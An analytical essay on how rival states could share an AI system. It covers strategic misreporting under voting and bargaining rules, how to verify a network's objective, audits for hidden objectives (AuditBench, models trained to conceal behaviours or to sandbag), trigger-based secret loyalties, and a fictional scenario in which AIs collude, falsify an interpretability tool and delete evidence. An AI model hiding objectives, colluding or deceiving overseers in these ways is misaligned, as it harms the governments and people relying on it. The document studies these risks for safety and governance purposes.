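Alice can gain by lying about her beliefs in the cake example, where she is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. With equal starting weights and honest reports, she expects 27. If she instead reports that both colours are equally likely and the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36, which is above one third, so the robot cuts the cake in half. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.9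 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By his own beliefs, Bob expects 18, which is less than an even split would give him. Bet-settling takes weight from bad forecasters, but the lie still helps Alice because she gives up only weight she doesn't need if the cake is red, and keeps enough to get half if it is green.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such lies have no general cure. Their theorem covers rules that pick one option from the voters' reported rankings. Suppose a rule meets four conditions:

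- at least three options can win;
- voters may have any ranking of the options;
- the rule does not use chance;
- no voter can ever gain by reporting a false ranking.

The rule must then be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one particular voter's favourite. The theorem already applies when two states choose among three policies.

Letting the rule use chance helps only a little. In 1978 Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule with chance must be a lottery over two kinds of simple rule. In one kind, a single voter chooses from a fixed menu. In the other, only two options can win. The simplest example is random dictatorship, in which a coin toss decides whose favourite wins. If A and B toss a coin for all the computing power in the earlier example, each has an expected utility of 0.5. This guarantees honesty but leaves both worse off than they would be under Nash's rule with honest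 reports.

The theorem also fails if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. Suppose A wants the shared system to spend 20% of its time on safety tests and B wants 60%. If the system uses the average, 40%, A can report 0% and bring the result down to 30%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) contrasts averaging with the median, which no party can move toward its ideal point by misreporting. The paper also proves that this protection is hard to extend to several questions whose answers must be consistent.

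Two reports have no middle one, so the states would have to add a fixed number as a third, as in the voting schemes that *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) analyses. If they fix it at 30%, the median of 20, 30 and 60 is 30, and A gains nothing by reporting 0. But the fixed number decides the result whenever it lies between the two ideals, so rivals would bargain over that number instead. The median also no longer protects against misreporting if voters' preferences can take any shape.

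### What side payments change

Payments can also remove the incentive to misstate preferences. Suppose A would pay up to 8 for a vaccine policy and B would pay up to 5 for a battery policy. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the system picks the policy with the highest total reported value, and a party whose report changes the choice pays what the change costs the others. The system picks the vaccine policy and A pays 5, even if A claims a value of 100. If the vaccine policy were worth only 3 to A, claiming 8 would still win, but A would have to pay 5. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies such payments to systems that learn from people's preferences.

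The parties must be able to express their utilities in money, which is difficult when national security is at stake. The payment also can't go to B, because B could then claim that batteries are worth 7 and collect 7. Two rival states would have to give the money to an outsider or destroy it.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent efficient deals even when the parties can pay each other. Suppose state A owns chips that state B might buy, and each knows only what the chips are worth to itself. The two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and both states are neutral about risk. Either state can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Then no procedure produces a sale in every case where the chips are worth more to B than to A. This holds even if honesty only has to be each state's best strategy on average,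 rather than against every report the other might make.

If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure produces a sale only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 25. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only about 16% of the total gain.

Rivals who negotiate over a shared AI system are in a similar position if each keeps secret how well it could do alone. However, the theorem does not apply when both sides know a deal is worthwhile. If the chips are worth at most 40 to A and at least 60 to B, both gain from a fixed price of 50, and neither has to report a value. Likewise, two states that were certain a race would be worse for both could sign fixed terms without first agreeing on how much worse.

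### Hiding caution under Nash's rule

Lies about risk have a surprisingly orderly effect on Nash's rule. In the computing example, A's true utility is its share *x* and B's is √(1 − *x*), and honest reports give A two thirds. Now let each state choose how cautious to appear. A reports *x*^a and B reports (1 − *x*)^b, where each exponent is above 0 and at most 1. An exponent of 1 gives a linear utility, which means neutrality about risk, and 0.5 gives a square root. If both states would get 0 without an agreement, the system maximises

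*x*^a × (1 − *x*)^b,

which gives A a share of a / (a + b). This share rises with a whatever B reports, and B's share rises with b whatever A reports. Both states therefore report an exponent of 1, and the system divides the computing equally.

| A reports | B reports | A's share | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (true) | Square root (true) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
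| Linear (true) | Linear (false) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Square root (false) | Square root (true) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Square root (false) | Linear (false) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that the same holds for risk-averse utility functions in general when two parties divide a single good. Each does best to report a linear utility, so they split the good equally whatever their true preferences. This is because Nash's rule gives each party at least half of the highest utility it reports. Under a linear report, half the utility means half the good, so either party can secure half.

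B's lie takes a sixth of the computing from A, and A cannot counter it because A's honest report is already linear. The lie does little other harm, since the equal split is Pareto-optimal and B is no longer disadvantaged by its caution. But if the outcome is an equal split whatever the states want, they could write that split into the agreement and skip the reports.

The result requires the states to report risk-averse utilities. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, also allowed parties to claim that they enjoy risk, and used a coin toss to award everything to one side if the reports were incompatible with a bargain. Many outcomes then become stable. In his example, which uses the same utilities, the cautious party can end up with anything from a quarter to half. A party that commits to its report first can choose among these outcomes.

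Lies can do more damage when there are several goods and the parties can also misstate which ones they prefer. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), no single report is then best against every opponent, and the result may not be Pareto-optimal. But some stable outcomes are attractive. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) showed that the stable outcomes include the allocations of a market in which both parties start with equal incomes. Even if both parties lied, A could still end up with more of the laboratories and B with more of the factories.

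### Learning goals from what people do

A system could watch what the parties do instead of asking what they want. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended this model to several people with different goals. Each person first demonstrates a way of doing a task, and the machine then acts to maximise the sum of the utilities it has inferred.

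If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later, they work like votes, and Gibbard's theorems apply. Suppose the machine aims for the average of two demonstrations. If A spends 30% of its research budget on batteries and B wants the machine to spend 60% of its time on them, B should demonstrate 2 × 60 − 30 = 90%. In the second version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration for a common type of learning algorithm, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. In a small grid test in the first version, honesty was best when the other person had similar goals but not when the other person wanted something else entirely.

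The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Fickinger and colleagues call such a procedure "collegial". Each person's total utility becomes

β × (utility of the demonstration) + (utility of what the machine does),

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, a misleading demonstration costs at least β and can gain at most *M*. Honesty is therefore always best when β is greater than *M*.

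A smaller β can still discourage lying. Suppose three people vote on three options by simple plurality, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the others vote for the second and third options. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4. If the voter also receives the value of the option they demonstrate, and this counts as much as the result, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the lie 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie when only the result counts, and a ninth when the demonstration counts equally.

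In Fickinger and colleagues' grid-world test, however, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100. This is a serious problem for a powerful AI system, whose later actions would probably matter far more than any demonstration. The remedy suits low-stakes cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught Tay to make racist comments within a day. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

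Even honest demonstrations may fail to reveal a compromise. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the second option has the highest total value, but each would demonstrate their favorite instead. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that rewards people only for actions they have not chosen before, so that their choices reveal a full ranking. With *M* options, the best possible total can be up to the order of √(*M* log *M*) times the procedure's expected total.

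### The price of strategyproof training

RLHF replaces demonstrations with comparisons between answers, and raters can lie about these too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that pooled training implicitly uses the Borda count, which gives raters a reason to lie. In the earlier example with three answers, B won even though 60% of people preferred A. If that majority falsely ranks B last, B's average falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%.

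Kleine Buening and colleagues calculated that with *k* raters, a strategyproof method, which rules out manipulation completely, may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average utility. To see why, suppose each rater has a different favourite worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and everyone values a compromise at nearly 1. The compromise has a total value of nearly *k*, while a dictatorship picks one rater's favourite, for a total of about 1. Choosing the dictator at random does no better.

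They therefore offer an algorithm that is only approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of an answer, such as its length or politeness.
2. Find the range of values that fits each rater's data reasonably well.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, for every combination of values within these ranges.
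4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Exaggeration achieves little because a rater whose value is already above the median can't move the median by claiming a higher one. A rater's remaining gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Part of the welfare loss also shrinks with more comparisons, but another part shrinks only with more raters, roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of raters. This second part is about 70 times smaller with 10,000 raters than with two.

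These guarantees also require the system to adjust each feature independently of the others. A chatbot might come close, since it can be polite in both long and short answers. A system serving two states that share a fixed supply of computing cannot do this, because more computing for vaccines leaves less for batteries.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside how to estimate preferences and ask which strategyproof rules exist once the parties have reported them. They show that every such rule in effect offers each party a menu that its own report cannot enlarge and gives it its favourite item. One such rule holds a separate vote on each question the system will face. Only the direction of a vote counts, so a party gains nothing by claiming to care more. They also prove that a single model can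 match the average results of random dictatorship. Two states could therefore get the expected benefits of a coin toss without letting one toss decide everything, as long as their utilities fit the linear form the proof assumes.

Honest reporting is easier to secure in some special settings. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select which of an AI system's outputs the system will learn from, and proves that neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The theorem covers only misreporting, so one party may still have much more influence than the other.

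### Which remedies suit a few powerful states

When a company collects ratings from thousands of people, each rater has little at stake, so the company can pay them to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a family of payment schemes that encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them directly. Taking the median also works well for large groups, as long as no party secretly controls many of the raters. These methods are harder to apply to two rival states. A state that expects a powerful AI system to shape its future would be unlikely to change its report for a fee, and the median of two reports depends on which third number the states add.

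Strict strategyproofness sacrifices less benefit when there are few parties. In the worst case, two states would get half of the best possible average benefit, compared with a thousandth for a thousand raters. Losing half would still be a large loss, and it could make the shared system less attractive than separate ones.

Voting on each question does not help two states much, since every disagreement is a tie. They could instead agree in advance that A decides some questions and B decides others. Neither would then gain by lying about what it wants, provided the questions are separate. If both sets of decisions use the same computers, the states would first have to divide the computing power.

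A more promising approach for states is to agree on terms that need few reports of what each wants. They could start with an equal division of each resource and make only the swaps that both accept. A lie might then prevent a useful swap or worsen its terms, but no state could lose its half without consenting. The states should still expect to miss some worthwhile swaps, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies.

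A state that could do well alone may not accept half, so it has a reason to exaggerate its own AI programme, and its rival has a reason to doubt its claims. Methods designed for raters do not address this lie, because raters have no comparable option of acting alone to misstate. The states would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a demonstration of the system one of them claims to have. Even a demonstration could mislead, because a state can show its best result and hide how often the system fails.

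## Checking that the system pursues the agreed objective

A state can negotiate a fair weight in the agreed objective and still end up with a system that serves its rival's interests. Dai assumed that merging AIs could rule this out by verifying the new system's objective once, while they built it. That is reasonable when the objective is written in code, as in the small planner that Desai and colleagues built, where anyone could read the starting weights and recompute the policy. Today's most capable systems are neural networks. Their developers use the objective to score the network's outputs during training rather than writing it into the finished network, and the network may learn to pursue something else.

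### Four things to check

Training produces a long list of numbers, the network's parameters. Engineers also call them weights, but they are different from the weights in a compromise objective. Two states that build a shared system would have to check the parameters and three other things.

| What the states check | What they can do now | What they cannot do yet |
|---|---|---|
| The written objective | Read the formula and work out its choices in sample cases | Read any part of it that is itself a neural network |
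| The training data and code | Search the files and rerun parts of the training | Rule out files designed to pass these checks |
| The trained parameters | Confirm that two copies are identical, and test how the network behaves | Read the learned objective from the numbers |
| The system that is running | Station inspectors in the data centre | Rely on a rival's chips to report truthfully what they run |

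The formula is the easiest part to check. Each state can apply it to invented disputes and look for errors, such as a utility scale ten times too large. But if a reward model supplies one state's utilities, that part of the formula is also a neural network and is harder to check. The states must also agree that the formula captures what they want. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that proving compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its political purpose.

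The training data are harder to check because a small part of them can matter a great deal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a hidden behaviour by training it on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. If someone scattered 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour among 10 million, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 26% chance of containing at least one. Diluting them this much might weaken the behaviour. A computer could search all 10 million, but the inspectors would need some idea of what to search for.

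The states also need proof that the declared data and code really produced the network. The developer can save the parameters at regular intervals during training, and an inspector can then repeat the training between two saved points and compare the results. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used other data in 100 of them. Repeating 50 intervals chosen at random would almost certainly expose this. If the developer used other data in only one interval, the chance of catching it would be 5%. Repeating all the training would catch this too, but it would take as much computation as the original run.

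Detecting data and code designed to fool a partial rerun is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Cryptographic proofs of training, which would let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its secrets, are also immature. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) places these proofs among the least developed of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, although treaties would need them most.

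Two states can easily check that they have the same network by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes that change if any of the network's parameters change. This check doesn't show what the network will pursue or whether someone changes it after launch.

### Why the parameters do not reveal an objective

Training adjusts billions of parameters together until the network's outputs score well, and no single parameter stands for state A's weight or for the value of a vaccine. Networks that learn different objectives can score equally well. Suppose the states train a system on 10,000 peacetime requests, and the best answer to each one divides the computing power equally. A network that learned to divide it equally in all circumstances would get a perfect score, but so would one that learned to divide it equally in peacetime and give everything to A if a war breaks out.

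In a later exchange about merging AIs, a critic told Dai that advanced AIs might have no explicit utility functions, or might have them encoded somewhere in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that an AI could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes without writing its function down. The merged machine could then maximise a weighted average of the outputs of the two AIs' parts.

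However, the outputs would have no common unit, the same difficulty that parties face whenever they add up their utilities. Dai accepted that the AIs would probably need to look inside the networks to set the weights.

An AI's values might also be too entangled with the rest of its network to separate. Dai saw no reason to doubt that there would be other AIs, nearly as intelligent, whose values were separable. These would outcompete the rest because they could merge and so coordinate better. He also expected AIs that improve themselves to end up with a stable, explicit form of their values, since this would protect the values from drift and manipulation. He argued that even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise.

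These are predictions about AIs that understand themselves far better than engineers understand today's systems. The last suggestion also leaves the original problem in place, because each AI would still have to check what the successor had learned. Two governments that want to build a shared system now can't wait for competition to produce networks with separable values.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

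Auditors may be able to discover an objective from its effects, even if they cannot read it directly. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in a blind experiment. They taught a language model about errors in the reward models that score AI systems' answers, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal this. The model's hidden objective was to give the answers it predicted reward models would score highly.

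Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective. Those three could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its answers. The successful teams searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret.

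Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. But in another auditing game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only the models' answers also could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the test many times. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are fairly harmless, such as constant flattery. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to reveal these behaviours under questioning. In each run, the investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

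| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model altered internally to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the model had to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

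A second AI model wrote the prompts for the last three tools. The attempt to make models more honest did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Rival states could mistake a false confession for proof of sabotage.

One hidden behaviour was favouritism, which rivals would particularly fear. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. But when the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

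The results depended on how the researchers trained the models. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged across the tools, when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training in concealment. The success rate was 22.2% when a model had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, and in that case no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide something would probably choose the second combination.

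A more capable investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge across a whole training run. Every model also had a planted behaviour for the investigator to find, so the success rates do not show how often it would wrongly accuse a model that had none. Such errors matter a great deal if an accusation could end a treaty.

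### What an auditor would need from a rival

Suppose A trains the shared system and B audits it. If A offers only a chat window, B is in the same position as the team that failed. B needs deeper access to confirm that the objective includes its agreed share, but if A hands over the parameters, B can also copy the system and run it without A's consent or retrain it to serve B alone. A therefore has good reason to refuse.

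AuditBench suggests an intermediate arrangement. Its three best tools need unusual control over the input, such as choosing the first words of an answer, but no view of the network's internals. A could grant that control without releasing the parameters. However, these tools helped least on the models that were hardest to audit.

The states could also hold the audit in one of the small computing clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, which rival states could physically secure together. B's auditors could run their tests there and leave with only the results. A would want to inspect the tests first to make sure they didn't leak secrets, and would learn from them what B was looking for.

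Marks and colleagues had no reason to give their teams false training data, but a rival might remove the incriminating files. B would first need proof that the data it received had produced the parameters it was auditing, and the methods for checking a training run in this way are unfinished.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to favour one party against its declared objective. In their 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could train such a loyalty into systems that later work for a government or an army. The systems would behave normally in tests and serve that person or group when an opportunity came. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering could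 affect every later version.

Forethought's report is mainly about people who seize power in their own country, but in a shared system, a secret loyalty would let one state take back what it had conceded in the bargaining. A small bias might be enough. In the vaccine and battery example, moving A's weight from 0.66 to 0.67 switched the machine from the flexible split to vaccine only.

B could look for open favouritism by inventing thousands of disputes, swapping the two states' names and checking that the system's decisions swapped as well. A system whose loyalty depends on a rare trigger could pass this test. If the trigger affected one dispute in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including an affected dispute. If the trigger were a secret phrase, random tests would almost certainly miss it. Experiments have shown that hidden behaviour can survive both further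 training and inspection.

### Joint training and sealed chips

The states could reduce the risk of sabotage by training the system together. Each would supply engineers, approve the data and code, and keep fingerprints of every file. Neither could then change a file without the other noticing. But if the agreed training method taught the network the wrong objective, both states could watch the whole process without noticing the error.

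Sealed hardware could provide some of the same protection when one state runs the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt them and sign them with a cryptographic key. A remote inspector could then confirm that thousands of chips had run an agreed program on a network with the right fingerprint, without seeing the network.

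*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report, argues that a breakable seal is enough for verification if nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Ansari recommends a similar standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections.

Each state would also need to trust that the sealed chip had no backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers three approaches: establishing trust in existing designs, developing a new design together, and using redundant or adversarial designs.

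No state could rely on such hardware today. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how states use AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably evade all three until research makes substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state.

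Ansari rates the hardware mechanisms on a four-level readiness scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts counting calculations on the chip itself at the third level, "requires R&D". The extra circuitry would be modest. One design adds 10,000 security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is under 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Time is a bigger obstacle. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and widespread use would take another four years. If they started in late 2026, the chips would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034.

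A state could honour the agreement in the shared system while building another system for itself in a secret data centre, which even perfect chips would not reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think states could control known facilities, if necessary by cutting the power. But they think finding hidden facilities would be the first task to become infeasible as dangerous systems need less computing. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In a search limited to large sites, the research institute Epoch AI located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

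*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. But much of this verification concerns what states build and how they use their chips, and a network's objective is harder to observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons, whereas no comparable instrument can detect an AI system's harmful potential before the harm occurs. A sealed chip could prove that an agreed program had trained a network, but this would not show whether the network had learned to favour A.

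### Consensus-1, a fictional treaty AI

AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the near future, describes a compromise that passes the visible checks but still betrays both governments. In one ending, the United States and China each rely on a superintelligent AI, and neither AI shares its government's goals. The two AIs propose a single successor to them both, Consensus-1, whose stated goal is the success of America, China and everyone else. They design it and its hardware together, and both countries replace their old chips under international monitoring.

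The deal is a compromise only between the two AIs. Expressed as a merged utility function, it gives each AI's goals a positive weight and the two governments' goals zero weight. Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of success and then kills almost everyone.

Monitoring the chip replacement could not have exposed this. The governments would have had to examine the objective independently, but they had come to depend on the AIs for that kind of work. Earlier in the story, the American AI builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, but falsely reports that the AI's own thoughts are harmless.

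The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) restarts the story in 2027 with different assumptions, including closer competition between American companies. Three AIs design another Consensus-1. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have goals of their own, while Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Consensus-1's public purpose is to enforce a treaty limiting AI development, but it will also secretly give Deep-2 half of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to manage for America and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 is averse to risk and wants to avoid a destructive war, much as a party's caution reduces its share under Nash's rule.

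Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, but Deep-2, which advises China, tells its government only about the treaty. America's leaders therefore knowingly accept their country's share, while China's leaders sign an agreement that gives them no share in space and are later overthrown. Even the three designers are not entirely sure that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals, although in the story they succeed.

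Both scenarios show that governments that leave the inspection to AI systems must first know whom those systems serve, though neither is evidence that such a deal is likely. Dai's premise takes this condition for granted, since his merging AIs inspect the new system themselves. In the 2026 version, the American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Agent-4 deletes evidence from its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and the human experts can't tell for certain which system to believe.

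## Who can change the objective later

Even if both states confirm that a shared system pursues the agreed objective at launch, one of them may be able to change that objective later. Fearon called this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer an agreement to a fight, yet fail to agree because one expects to become strong enough to break the agreement and can't convincingly promise not to. The other side then does better to fight, or to build its own system, before its position weakens.

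A concession can create this problem by shifting the balance of power. In one of Fearon's examples, Finland's leaders refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 because they feared he would use the stronger position to demand more. Letting a rival host a shared AI system is a similar concession, since the host gains the practical ability to halt, copy or retrain it.

### When the host keeps the agreement

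In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, each state could expect 40 from a war. Suppose the two states build a shared system instead. It gives their goals equal weight and will provide each of them with half the prize, but it runs in A's territory. Once it works, A has a 90% chance of seizing it and taking everything. An attempt costs A 20 in damage and lost trade, and leaves A with none of the prize if it fails. A therefore keeps the agreement only if

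agreed share × prize ≥ chance of success × prize − cost.

The left side is 50 and the right side is 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, so A will try to seize the system. Other figures give different results:

| Chance of success | Cost | Prize | A expects from seizing | A's agreed half | Does A keep the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 100 | 70 | 50 | No |
| 60% | 20 | 100 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 45 | 50 | Yes |
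| 60% | 20 | 1,000 | 580 | 500 | No |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the size of the prize. An agreement that is safe when the states sign it may therefore break down as the system becomes more valuable, unless a state that breaks it would also lose more.

Sanctions may do little to deter a party from seizing the system. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that states can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty afterwards. But a state that secretly started an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. The penalty would then fall only on states that tried and failed. If A risks only a penalty of 100 for a failed attempt, it still expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from seizing the system. The penalty would have to be 400, or four times the whole prize, to make A content with its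 half.

Offering A a larger share does not work in the original case either. A will keep the agreement only for 70 or more, and B will sign only for 40 or more, which adds up to 110, more than there is to divide. In Powell's 2006 account of war, bargaining breaks down when power will shift by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here A's position would improve by 30, from 40 to 70, while peace saves only 20.

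An advance payment could make the deal work. If A gives B something worth 10 before the system starts, and the objective then gives A 70 and B 30, A ends up with 60 and B with 40. A no longer gains by seizing the system, and B gets as much as it would from a war. But A must pay from what it already owns, because the prize does not exist yet, and B must be able to keep the payment whatever A does later.

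### Quitting after a lost bet

Settling bets gives the losing party a reason to break the agreement, even if its rival has no advantage over it. Critch and Russell recognised that the principals must stay willing to uphold the agreement after losing a bet, but their theorem does not show that they will.

Suppose the cake turns out to be red, so Alice is due to get all of it. Bob cannot renegotiate, because any change that helped him would leave Alice with less. He could still try to grab the cake. If that leads to a scuffle in which each loses 5 and has an even chance of getting the whole cake, Bob expects 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10, which is more than the 0 he would get otherwise.

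Alice would do the same if the cake were green. If both foresee this, the bet is worth only 10 to each, whatever the colour, instead of 27. They would do better to agree on an even split, which gives each 20 and leaves neither with a reason to start a scuffle.

A smaller bet could last. Suppose the robot can also cut the cake into quarters, and each party values one quarter at 10 and three quarters at 25. If the loser always receives a quarter, the loser gains nothing by fighting. Each party then expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than under the full bet but more than under the even split. The guarantee has to cover the loser's share of the cake, because a minimum weight might not protect Bob. The robot gives him no cake whenever his weight is below a third.

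The danger is greater when the loser also hosts the hardware. In the second row of the table, A is the host, and it keeps the agreement because half the prize is worth more than the 40 it expects from seizing the system. If A's share falls with its weight, and each day B's model gives the system's observations a probability of 0.6 while A's gives them 0.5, A's share is 41% after two days and 37% after three. A would then have a reason to seize the system on the third day.

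A might wait longer if it still trusted its own model, because it would expect to regain the weight. In the grid-world run where the weights shifted gradually, Desai and colleagues found that the losing principal's forecast stayed high until the system changed course. B might therefore get little warning before A turned against the agreement.

### Why nobody can write the objective once and leave it

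If the states could write a complete objective, they could try to prevent these problems by sealing the system and destroying every means of changing it, but people leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when they do. In the model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, all of which depend on limited resources, but the machine's objective mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The machine loses nothing by neglecting a feature outside its objective, so it keeps taking resources from that feature as long as doing so raises its score.

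In a small example with two principals, states A and B share a system that divides 90 units of river water among A's vaccine plants, B's battery plants and the river itself. Each state's utility is the square root of the water its plants receive plus the square root of the water left in the river.

| | Vaccine plants | Battery plants | River | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
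| Before the system starts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Objective omits the river | 45 | 45 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Objective includes the river | 15 | 15 | 60 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The system whose objective omits the river treats the two states equally, but both would have been better off without the system. The damage is limited here because the river can do no worse than run dry. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify conditions under which a machine that keeps maximising an incomplete objective makes the person worse off without limit. They also show that people can do better by updating the objective as the machine works.

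Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract that has gaps because nobody can foresee or describe every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes will usually walk around a vase even if the contract never mentions vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Law and custom supply the terms missing from the worker's contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could also draw on such unwritten terms.

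Rival states share fewer customs than an employer and a worker, and they have no court that both must obey. If the system meets a situation that the agreement does not cover, somebody has to decide what the agreement means. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever a contract about it leaves open. By that definition, a state that alone fills the gaps in a shared objective owns the system, even if that objective gives its rival half the weight.

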